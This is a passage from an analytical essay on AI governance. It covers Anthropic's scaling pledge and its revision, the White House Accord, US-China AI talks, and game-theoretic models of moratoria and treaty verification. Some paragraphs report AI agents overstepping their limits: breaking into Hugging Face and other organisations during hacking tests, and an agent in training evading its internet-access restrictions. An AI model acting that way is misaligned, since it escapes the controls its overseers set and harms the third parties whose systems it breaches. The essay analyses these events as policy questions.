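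If a model reaches the tripwire, its developer may release it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so well that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it. In practice, such a developer would probably have to pause development when warning signs appeared.

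It is hard to tell when a model has reached the tripwire. Ideally, researchers would test whether novices could make and release a real weapon with the model's help, but nobody can responsibly run that experiment. Researchers could give novices similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the part of a future model, to find out where advice helps most. In 2024 most tests only checked whether a model could answer difficult questions about biology or chemistry. A model that fails such a test is unlikely to be much use to a terrorist, but one that passes may be no use either, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through the work.

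### Two ways to find the promise cheap

Karnofsky calls such a rule "an appealing compromise" between people who think the capability could arrive at any moment and people who think it is distant or will never come. The first group expects important safeguards soon, while the second expects the company to do little beyond running tests. A and B reason the same way in the opening bargain, but Karnofsky gives this argument only a couple of sentences. He puts more weight on companies being able to plan their safeguards in advance and try out rules that governments might later adopt.

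Anthropic was not a sceptic like B. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) predicted that the next set of requirements might become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. A company that expects the capability can still think a pause unlikely if it also expects to have the safeguards ready. The following invented forecasts show how different views can make the promise look equally cheap:

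| | Chance that the capability appears | Chance that safeguards are late if it does | Chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that doubts the capability | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Company that trusts its engineers | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Worried observer | 90% | 60% | 54% |

If a pause would cost either company 100, one company expects to lose 4 from the promise and the other 4.5, not counting the cost of tests and safeguards. The observer thinks the same promise is more likely than not to make a company pause, so all three can support it.

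Anthropic received no money for its pledge, but it did gain some acceptance. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay of April 2026, that many people who feared AI saw the pledge as a compromise that made it acceptable for the company to carry on for the time being. Like A, they made an immediate concession in return for a promise about the future.

The compromise cannot satisfy everyone. Karnofsky acknowledges that people who think the danger is huge and imminent may never find the tests cautious enough, because nobody can rule out a hidden capability. Some people at the other extreme think that weighing the risks of an innovation in advance is never useful.

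### The pledge of 2023

Anthropic's pledge, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and promised stronger safeguards at each level. The levels were based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic would pause training or delay release if it became able to build more powerful models before it could meet their safety requirements. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, described this commitment as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

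Anthropic tried to design tests that would trigger before a model became dangerous. It planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The tests were meant to leave a sixfold margin, so if a model would become dangerous at 600 units, they would trigger at 100. A model that didn't trigger them at 99 units would be tested again at 396, before it reached 600.

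If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume without the safeguards if it found the test too cautious, but only after writing a better test and updating the policy. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission. Anthropic also said it might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless pursuit of AI.

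Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024 to let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Readers could easily miss the exception, which was in a footnote, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

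The pledge had one real test, in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that its latest model was below the weapons threshold. It turned on the next level of protection, ASL-3, which included software that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Because it considered these safeguards adequate, it did not have to pause. Karnofsky, who had joined the company that January, believes it would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. But Anthropic could also change what the pledge required, and in May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affected the risk.

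### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Its main differences from the original are as follows:

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Strongest future safeguards | Anthropic's own obligations | Mostly recommendations to the whole industry |
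| What rivals do | Matters only in an extreme emergency | Helps decide what Anthropic must do |
| Public reporting | Test results where possible | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, after consulting the trust |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two situations in which the company would still delay. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risk under control, and it would delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

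Neither situation covers a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the case most likely to worry people who fear AI. Anthropic also admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies, so the default matters a great deal. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and adds more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. If it cannot tell what rivals are doing, it therefore stays with the weaker safeguards, where the old policy would have kept the stronger ones.

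Anthropic kept its existing protections and took on some new duties. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because other companies' models are also dangerous, it must explain this in its risk report and get approval from both the board and the trust.

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April 2026 it added that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations, and later that month it gave the trust the power to approve outside reviewers. In July it clarified that its threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI tools doubled a pace of progress that would otherwise have halved, because the overall pace would stay the same and the threshold is meant to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic says the threshold is difficult to define in practice, which also makes it difficult to make a firm promise about it.

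### Would a lone pause help?

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what every developer does, so a company that paused alone might let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic's argument requires a lone pause to do harm, whereas in Barrett's model of environmental treaties, a country that cuts pollution alone always helps the others. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if all AI companies carry on and 4% if they all pause. If only the most careful company pauses, the chance might rise to 11% because careless companies take the lead, or fall to 9% because one fewer company is pushing the technology forward and governments take the pause as a warning. At 11%, even people who are terrified of AI should not want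 a lone pause, but at 9% they should, and the company's objection is then about what it would lose by pausing.

Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, expects the opposite in most circumstances. He describes a wide grey zone in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot persuade others that it is dangerous. More than nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk from its models was high. A company that paused in this zone might seem to be raising a false alarm, and some rivals would take advantage of its absence.

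Karnofsky's other main argument is about measurement. Anthropic runs the tests that determine whether its own obligations apply, like B editing the bulletin. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have had very serious consequences for the company. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. Lighter consequences reduce this pressure, but so would having an outsider make the judgement, so his argument is a stronger objection to self-assessment than to the pause itself.

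He also thought the higher safeguards were out of reach. Protecting a model against the best state-backed hackers might have required a pause of years, and he found that such distant goals motivated staff less than ambitious but achievable ones. He wishes the original policy had read less like a unilateral promise to pause.

### Who could have enforced the pledge

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep the promise, but he insists that it was a promise and that people had relied on it. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, who had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Another critic, Oliver Habryka, recalled that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, agreed that many colleagues had made the commitments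 sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and that this deserved criticism.

According to Mowshowitz, the enforcement mechanism was that people would be angry if Anthropic broke its word. He objects to Karnofsky treating this anger as a further reason to avoid such commitments. If critics relented whenever a company had a good reason to change its mind, their anger would deter very little.

The compliance constraint shows how weak this mechanism was. Suppose the company would lose 100 units of value from a pause and 10, through lost trust, from withdrawing the pledge. If it puts the chance of a pause at 5%, its expected loss from keeping the pledge is only 5, so it keeps it. Once the chance passes 10%, it does better to withdraw. A company is therefore likely to withdraw this kind of pledge before the trigger arrives, because the expected loss from keeping it grows as the trigger becomes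 more likely.

The timing of version 3.0 fits this account, because the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would reach the next thresholds within two years. It also fits Karnofsky's statement that he had been pushing for a better design for about a year, so the timing does not show which motive mattered more. Either way, Anthropic did not have to break the policy, since its own procedure allowed the board to rewrite it first.

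Few people had both the power and the motive to stop the change. The directors could have refused it, but they were also responsible for a business that a pause would have hurt. Employees could have resigned, though some publicly supported the revision. Customers and investors would mostly have lost from a pause, and a voluntary policy gave outsiders no obvious way to force one. People also get angriest at companies that make promises. One reader of Mowshowitz's essay complained that people were punishing Anthropic for a broken promise more than they punished OpenAI, which the reader thought had never taken safety seriously.

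The promise to set aside money for a pause came closest to a commitment device. It would have made pausing easier to afford, but nobody could collect the money if the company failed to pause. A deposit that the company would forfeit to an outsider would have been stronger, but it might have to be larger than any company could spare, because losing it would have to be worse than losing a lead in AI.

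Karnofsky anticipated much of this in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He wrote that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to "stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities", and that the approach would eventually need outside auditors and regulation. He also suggested that early pledges include an escape clause in case a rival without similar rules was close to building more capable models. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and note that California, New York and the European Union used them as a foundation for laws. But in February 2026, Karnofsky thought governments had not come close to requiring a pause under specified conditions.

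### Pauses after incidents

Both OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work a few months later. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post, that it then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during faulty tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

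OpenAI ended its August pauses when it decided that it could continue, and it began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Later that month it paused again. According to Press Trust of India, an agent in training had evaded restrictions on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and suspended other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. It set no date for resuming but said it would do so once it was confident in additional safeguards, which again left the company to judge when its own condition had been met.

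These pauses show that a company may pause training without a binding pledge when continuing looks worse for it. After a break-in, more training could lead to further attacks, lawsuits or investigations, so a short pause may satisfy the compliance constraint by itself. The companies were also responding to events that had already happened, which made the danger easier to recognize than one inferred from a test. But a pause that follows an incident comes too late to prevent it, and a tax tied to the temperature has the same problem.

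OpenAI had a conditional policy of its own, so its restraint was not purely voluntary. As Karnofsky described the policy in 2024, OpenAI would stop developing a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level in hacking, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of its caution came from the policy and how much from the attack.

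The hardest case under Anthropic's old pledge would have been a long pause before any disaster, while competitors kept going. None of this resembles that case. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Pausing some training environments for a few weeks probably doesn't meet that condition.

### The White House Accord

By September some companies wanted others to slow down with them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. President Donald Trump opposed slowing AI and, according to the Associated Press, vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" it. That day he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

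The signatories, whom Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists, were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

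- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, especially around hacking and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agree to meet to set standards, and they accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

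Under the accord, the companies take on the same duties from the start, whatever their models can do, and none of the four layers requires them to stop training while they fix a problem. Trump could therefore sign it without accepting a slowdown. Amodei could sign because he had asked for outside evaluators as a first step towards a slowdown. Zuckerberg, who had suggested shortly before that the industry did not need to slow down, called the accord a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended. He and Amodei disagreed about the pace of AI development, but both could support the same audits.

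Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a single method of testing. A company could therefore meet its terms with either a thorough investigation or a brief review of paperwork. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public might not learn what they found. Anthropic's policy goes further on disclosure by asking outside reviewers of its risk reports to publish their views. But it requires such a review only in limited circumstances, such as when a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, while the accord asks for outside checks without these conditions.

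Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and Business Standard notes that it is not a new law. Compliance should be easy while an audit costs little compared with a company's income and reassures its customers. It would be harder if an auditor found a serious fault just before an important release. The pressure to comply would again have to come mainly from concern for reputation, and vague duties make a breach difficult to prove.

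The government's first steps after the signing did little to change this. That same day, Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. He had also said he would choose someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". An overseer could urge companies to comply, but would need legal powers to force them to.

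### Agreement without a shared forecast

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas had proposed a similar approach for researchers in 2021, in *Bridging the Gap*. They worried that people concerned with AI's present harms and people concerned with its long-term dangers had split into two camps whose quarrel would delay urgent policy. They suggested that the camps use Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements to cooperate on selected projects while keeping their own views. For example, someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about losing control of AI might both support independent audits.

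Their proposal concerns researchers who want policies that serve both their aims. Companies have more to lose than the researchers do, since they may lose a product if an audit reveals a fault. One researcher might also want an audit of how the software treats job applicants, while the other might want an audit of whether a model deceives its testers. Even if they agree that audits are useful, they may argue over who should pay for each kind.

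In 2025 two groups with opposing forecasts about AI wrote a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* to find common ground. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects would spread over decades, as electricity's did. The two groups agreed that transparency and auditing were worthwhile, that governments should learn to track the industry, and that a secret, runaway acceleration of AI research would be bad.

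Transparency suits both the people who fear the danger and those who doubt it, because it is a small burden if AI progress is slow and gives early warning if it is fast. It is a much lighter burden than a pause, so the doubters have less reason to abandon it when their forecast starts to look wrong. But if the reports did reveal a runaway acceleration, the two groups would still have to agree on who should stop, and by then stopping would be much harder than publishing a report.

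## AI agreements between the United States and China

The White House Accord covers six American companies, and a Chinese developer could continue its work regardless of what those companies did. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents, but they did not agree to limit any AI system.

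### Two accounts of the same talks

Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, made the agreement at the White House in late September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". According to the fact sheet, both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's statement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

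The two governments also give different dates for the first talks. China's Commerce Ministry counts a September session as the first dialogue and describes it as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* cites the American administration as saying that the inaugural talks would be in November.

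Their public statements about the danger overlap more than their aims do:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| View of AI | "Almost completely good", with "some bad elements" (Trump) | Security risks that need joint prevention (Xi) |
| Dangers or safeguards named | Uncontrollable agents; cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups | AI must always remain under human control |
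| Wider aim | Keep the American lead and avoid misunderstandings | A fairer system of global governance, with a central role for the United Nations |
| What it opposes | "Globalist regulation" | American export controls |

According to these accounts, the agreement requires the two governments to meet again and set up the channel. Neither has to share test results, limit a model or report any particular incident. Both could accept it whatever they believed about the danger, because talking requires little of them. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

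### When a government would send a warning

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one likely trigger for using the channel is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face in July would clearly fit Triolo's description but might not fit Chan's.

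Triolo says that both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them. Even a company may not know immediately what its systems have done. According to OpenAI, its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not realize until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

A government that knows about an incident still needs a reason to admit it. Suppose a warning would do it 10 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, while retaliation would do it 40 units of harm if the other side traced an unexplained attack to it. If a warning would prevent the retaliation, the government should send one when it sees more than a 25% chance that the other side will trace the attack. The other side must also believe the warning, which it may doubt because a government could attack on purpose and then report an accident.

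### The meetings in November

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved.

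VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech report also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The partners in the hospital venture had a shared text, even if they interpreted it differently, but the only record of this agreement is one side's description of a conversation.

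The United States and China had confirmed the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網. Neither government appears to have announced a result by 4 December, so whether the round took place remains unconfirmed.

Meanwhile, the dispute over chips worsened. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. On 4 December a Chinese spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

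### A model of a moratorium

Either government can join a dialogue while its companies race ahead, but a joint halt would require both to give something up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each state's own interest. It defines superintelligence as AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually all economically relevant fields. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

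In the model, each of two states either races or pauses. A state that pauses puts maximum effort into safety, which slows it down, but one of the two still eventually builds the technology. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose system is safe is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A catastrophe costs both states C, which can be larger than 1. A state's expected payoff is

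P(win) × [s_own − (1 − s_own) × C] + P(lose) × [s_rival × (1 − W) − (1 − s_rival) × C]

Here s is the chance that the winner's system is safe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a win by a racing state carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing (W = 1), and a state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82% of the time. That speed advantage corresponds to one of the paper's lower settings for technological uncertainty. The payoffs to either state are then as follows:

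| | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

If a catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If a catastrophe is five times as bad (C = 5), each does best by copying the other, and if it is ten times as bad (C = 10), each does better by pausing, whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues call these three worlds Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. In a fourth world, Subversion, one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the other races because it would otherwise probably lose.

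Two thresholds separate the worlds. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

C ≥ ((1 − r) × W / r) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

where r is the risk that comes with racing, here 15%, q is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and B measures the speed gained by racing, here 1.5. These values of C produce each world:

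| | Evenly matched | Leader has a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Trust: both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion: only the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony: both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If W is 0.7, the two thresholds for evenly matched states fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because a sprint is then less likely to succeed.

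The 15% risk is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of such a disaster, while median estimates for human extinction were often around 5%. They acknowledge significant uncertainty in these surveys. The figure also determines how much speed a racer gains, so changing it changes both the risk and the speed gained.

They argue that fear of losing control is rising and that a moratorium may therefore be closer than people assume. Their evidence comes mostly from 2023 and 2024 and from Western countries, and includes an executive order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025. Little of it shows what leaders in Beijing believe.

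### When the two governments estimate the risk differently

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same risk and leave differing beliefs to future work. The calculation below extends their model and is not one of their results. It keeps the two states evenly matched, with W at 1, C at 5 and the same speed gain from racing. Each state has its own estimate of the risk of racing, applies it to whichever racer wins, and knows the other's estimate.

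A state whose estimate is below about 6.5% races whatever its rival does. One whose estimate is above about 22.5% always pauses. In between, a state copies its rival. Combining these types gives the following outcomes:

| One state's estimate | The other's estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | Both race |
| 15% | 2% | Both race |
| 30% | 2% | The worried state pauses and the sceptic races |
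| 15% | 15% | Both pause or both race |
| 30% | 15% | Both pause |
| 30% | 30% | Both pause |

One sceptical government is enough to prevent a mutual pause, however worried the other is. In the second row, a government that sees a 15% risk joins a race it would rather avoid. The third row looks like Subversion, but the cause is the governments' beliefs rather than a gap in ability. A moderately worried government may pause if the other is very worried, because it can be sure the other won't race.

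The worried government could also compensate the sceptic, perhaps with trade concessions. The sceptic, which puts the risk at 2%, expects 0.72 from racing alone and 0.50 from a mutual pause, so it would want at least 0.22 in compensation. The worried government, which puts the risk at 30%, would go from −1.04 to 0.50 if the sceptic paused, so it has good reason to offer something. In the opening bargain, B's scepticism made its promise easy to give, because B had to stop only if a sign appeared. Scepticism makes an immediate pause harder to agree to, because the less a government fears AI, the more it thinks it gives up by stopping now.

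### The belief that one's own AI is safe

A government may also think AI is dangerous in its rival's hands and safe in its own. Bessent said in November that American companies needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Suppose each state puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% if it wins the AI race and at 30% if its rival wins. If both race, each expects a 16% chance of catastrophe. Each still prefers racing to pausing, because racing raises its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.72 if the rival pauses, and from −1.04 to −0.31 if the rival races. Fear of AI leads both states to race, since each thinks its rival's victory would be much more dangerous than its own.

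But both states prefer a mutual pause, worth 0.50, to a mutual race, worth −0.31. They could therefore sign the same moratorium, each believing that it was restraining the dangerous party. Evenly matched states would also gain from such an agreement under any shared estimate of the risk above zero, so it would not be the kind of bet that Gilboa and colleagues distrust. The difficulty is compliance, because each state would do still better by racing in secret.

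Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states might deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. A state that fears only its rival's AI has more reason to attack, because sabotage might remove the danger, whereas a state that also fears its own AI would have to stop its own project too.

### How likely detection has to be

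The model can also show how likely detection must be for a moratorium to hold. If the only punishment for racing in secret is that the other state finds out in time and races too, the chance of detection must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. The same condition applies in the inspection game.

With C at 5, a government that puts the risk at 2% expects 0.72 from undetected cheating, 0.50 from complying and 0.39 from a mutual race. It would gain 0.22 by cheating and lose 0.11 if caught, so the chance of detection has to be at least 0.22 / 0.33, or about 67%. The result depends heavily on what the government believes:

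| Believed risk from racing | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 5% | 21% |
| Above about 6.5% | None |

A government that sees no danger loses nothing if the agreement collapses, so it will comply only if violations are certain to be detected or it faces some other penalty. A government that sees a larger danger doesn't need to be deterred, but it may still want verification that its rival has stopped.

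The chance of detection needed to deter cheating also depends on the cheater's prospects. If a secret head start gave the sceptic a 65% chance of winning rather than 82%, a 40% chance of detection would be enough. The length of the secret project matters too. If inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing it each month, their overall chance reaches 67% after about eleven months. If faster methods let the cheater finish in five months, inspectors would need a 20% chance each month to reach the same 67%.

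One proposal would build enforcement into the chips. A secure processor, sealed with the chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, would check that each computation follows agreed rules and could block any that does not. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Onni Aarne and James Petrie use game theory to argue that an agreement covering all AI-relevant chips could be stable under reasonable assumptions about states' preferences and the risk of catastrophe. Blocking a breach at once would leave a cheater little time to gain a lead, but the processor could block breaches only on chips fitted with it.

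### What inspectors could count

Proposals for limiting AI usually start with computing power, because the largest training runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Roughly speaking, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10^26 operations in a month and draw 140 megawatts. Ten thousand would take about ten months and draw 14 megawatts, a load that is much easier to hide among ordinary data centres.

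Akash Wasil and colleagues surveyed ten methods of checking such limits in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Some need no cooperation from the suspected state, some need its permission and others need special hardware. The main options compare as follows:

| Method | What it can detect | How a cheater might evade it | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large data centres | Spread the chips over small sites | Little that spies cannot already see |
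| Records of chip production and sales | Chips missing from the count | Smuggle chips or make them secretly | Suppliers and customers |
| Visits to data centres | Undeclared chips and connections | Run banned work between visits | Security weaknesses and military users |
| Devices in or beside the chips | The size and kind of computation | Tamper with the device or use other chips | Models and methods, if the device leaks |
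| Interviews and whistleblowers | Projects that the other methods miss | Intimidate staff | Anything the staff know |

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes a way to detect illegal training runs. Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training runs, and the inspectors would check that the snapshots matched it. They could do this without examining every chip. If an illegal run used 1% of a country's chips, and each of those chips held a snapshot from the run, a random sample of 300 chips would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

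That calculation works only if inspectors know where all the chips are. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Chinese companies are also using more of their own chips. Alibaba is training its next flagship model on in-house chips, according to Anews, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. A register of American chips would miss these, so American export controls may reduce the share of Chinese computing that American records can help count.

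*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, is more optimistic. It identifies six largely independent approaches, from security features in chips to programmes for whistleblowers, and argues that states could eventually combine them so that one detects violations another misses. But developers have not yet built or stress-tested some of the technology.

Inspections could reveal more sensitive information under an AI agreement than under a missile agreement. Inspectors at Votkinsk could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring it. The same AI chip can run a hospital's software and later select military targets, so inspectors have to learn what it is computing. Companies and armed forces may also use the same data centres, so inspectors looking for one activity may discover another.

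Ideally, a monitoring device would report only whether a computation broke the rules, but both states would have to trust it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, and the company denied the allegations. An American monitor inside a Chinese data centre would raise at least as much suspicion. The two countries might have to design the device together, or each inspect and test randomly chosen copies.

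Even perfect monitoring of large training runs would miss some dangers. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, work that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years. A limit on training compute would therefore have to fall over time, which would make it harder to enforce and affect more ordinary users. A limit on training alone would also not stop existing models from carrying out an attack like the one in which agents broke into Hugging Face.

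### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

An agreement that requires a pause only after a warning would again let the sceptic sign while expecting to give up little. Otto Barten, director of the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* in November 2024. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Barten developed the idea in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Developers using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

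The treaty therefore has two triggers. The amount of computing determines who must accept audits, and the institutes' judgement determines who must stop. Inspectors could measure the amount of computing if verification works. A sceptical government that sees a 5% chance of a pause order expects to lose only 0.05 × 0.22, or about 0.01, compared with 0.22 from pausing at once. A worried government gets a promise of a pause in the circumstances it fears.

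If the order comes, the sceptic faces the full loss unless it has changed its mind. In the example, it would willingly stay in a mutual pause once its estimate of the chance that racing would end in catastrophe rose from 2% to 6.5%. That would take evidence about 3.4 times as likely if racing would end in catastrophe as if it would not. The treaty would be easier to keep if its trigger were something that would alarm the sceptics, and the parties could ask each other what that would be before signing.

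Scientists have tried to describe such a trigger. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Beijing proposed red lines for AI, including one that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The parties could still disagree about whether a system had crossed that line, because people already use AI to write much of the code for new AI and can say they approved every step.

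Somebody then has to declare that a system has crossed the line. Suppose an institute recognizes a real danger 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time, and that institutes make their mistakes independently. The choice of voting rule makes a large difference:

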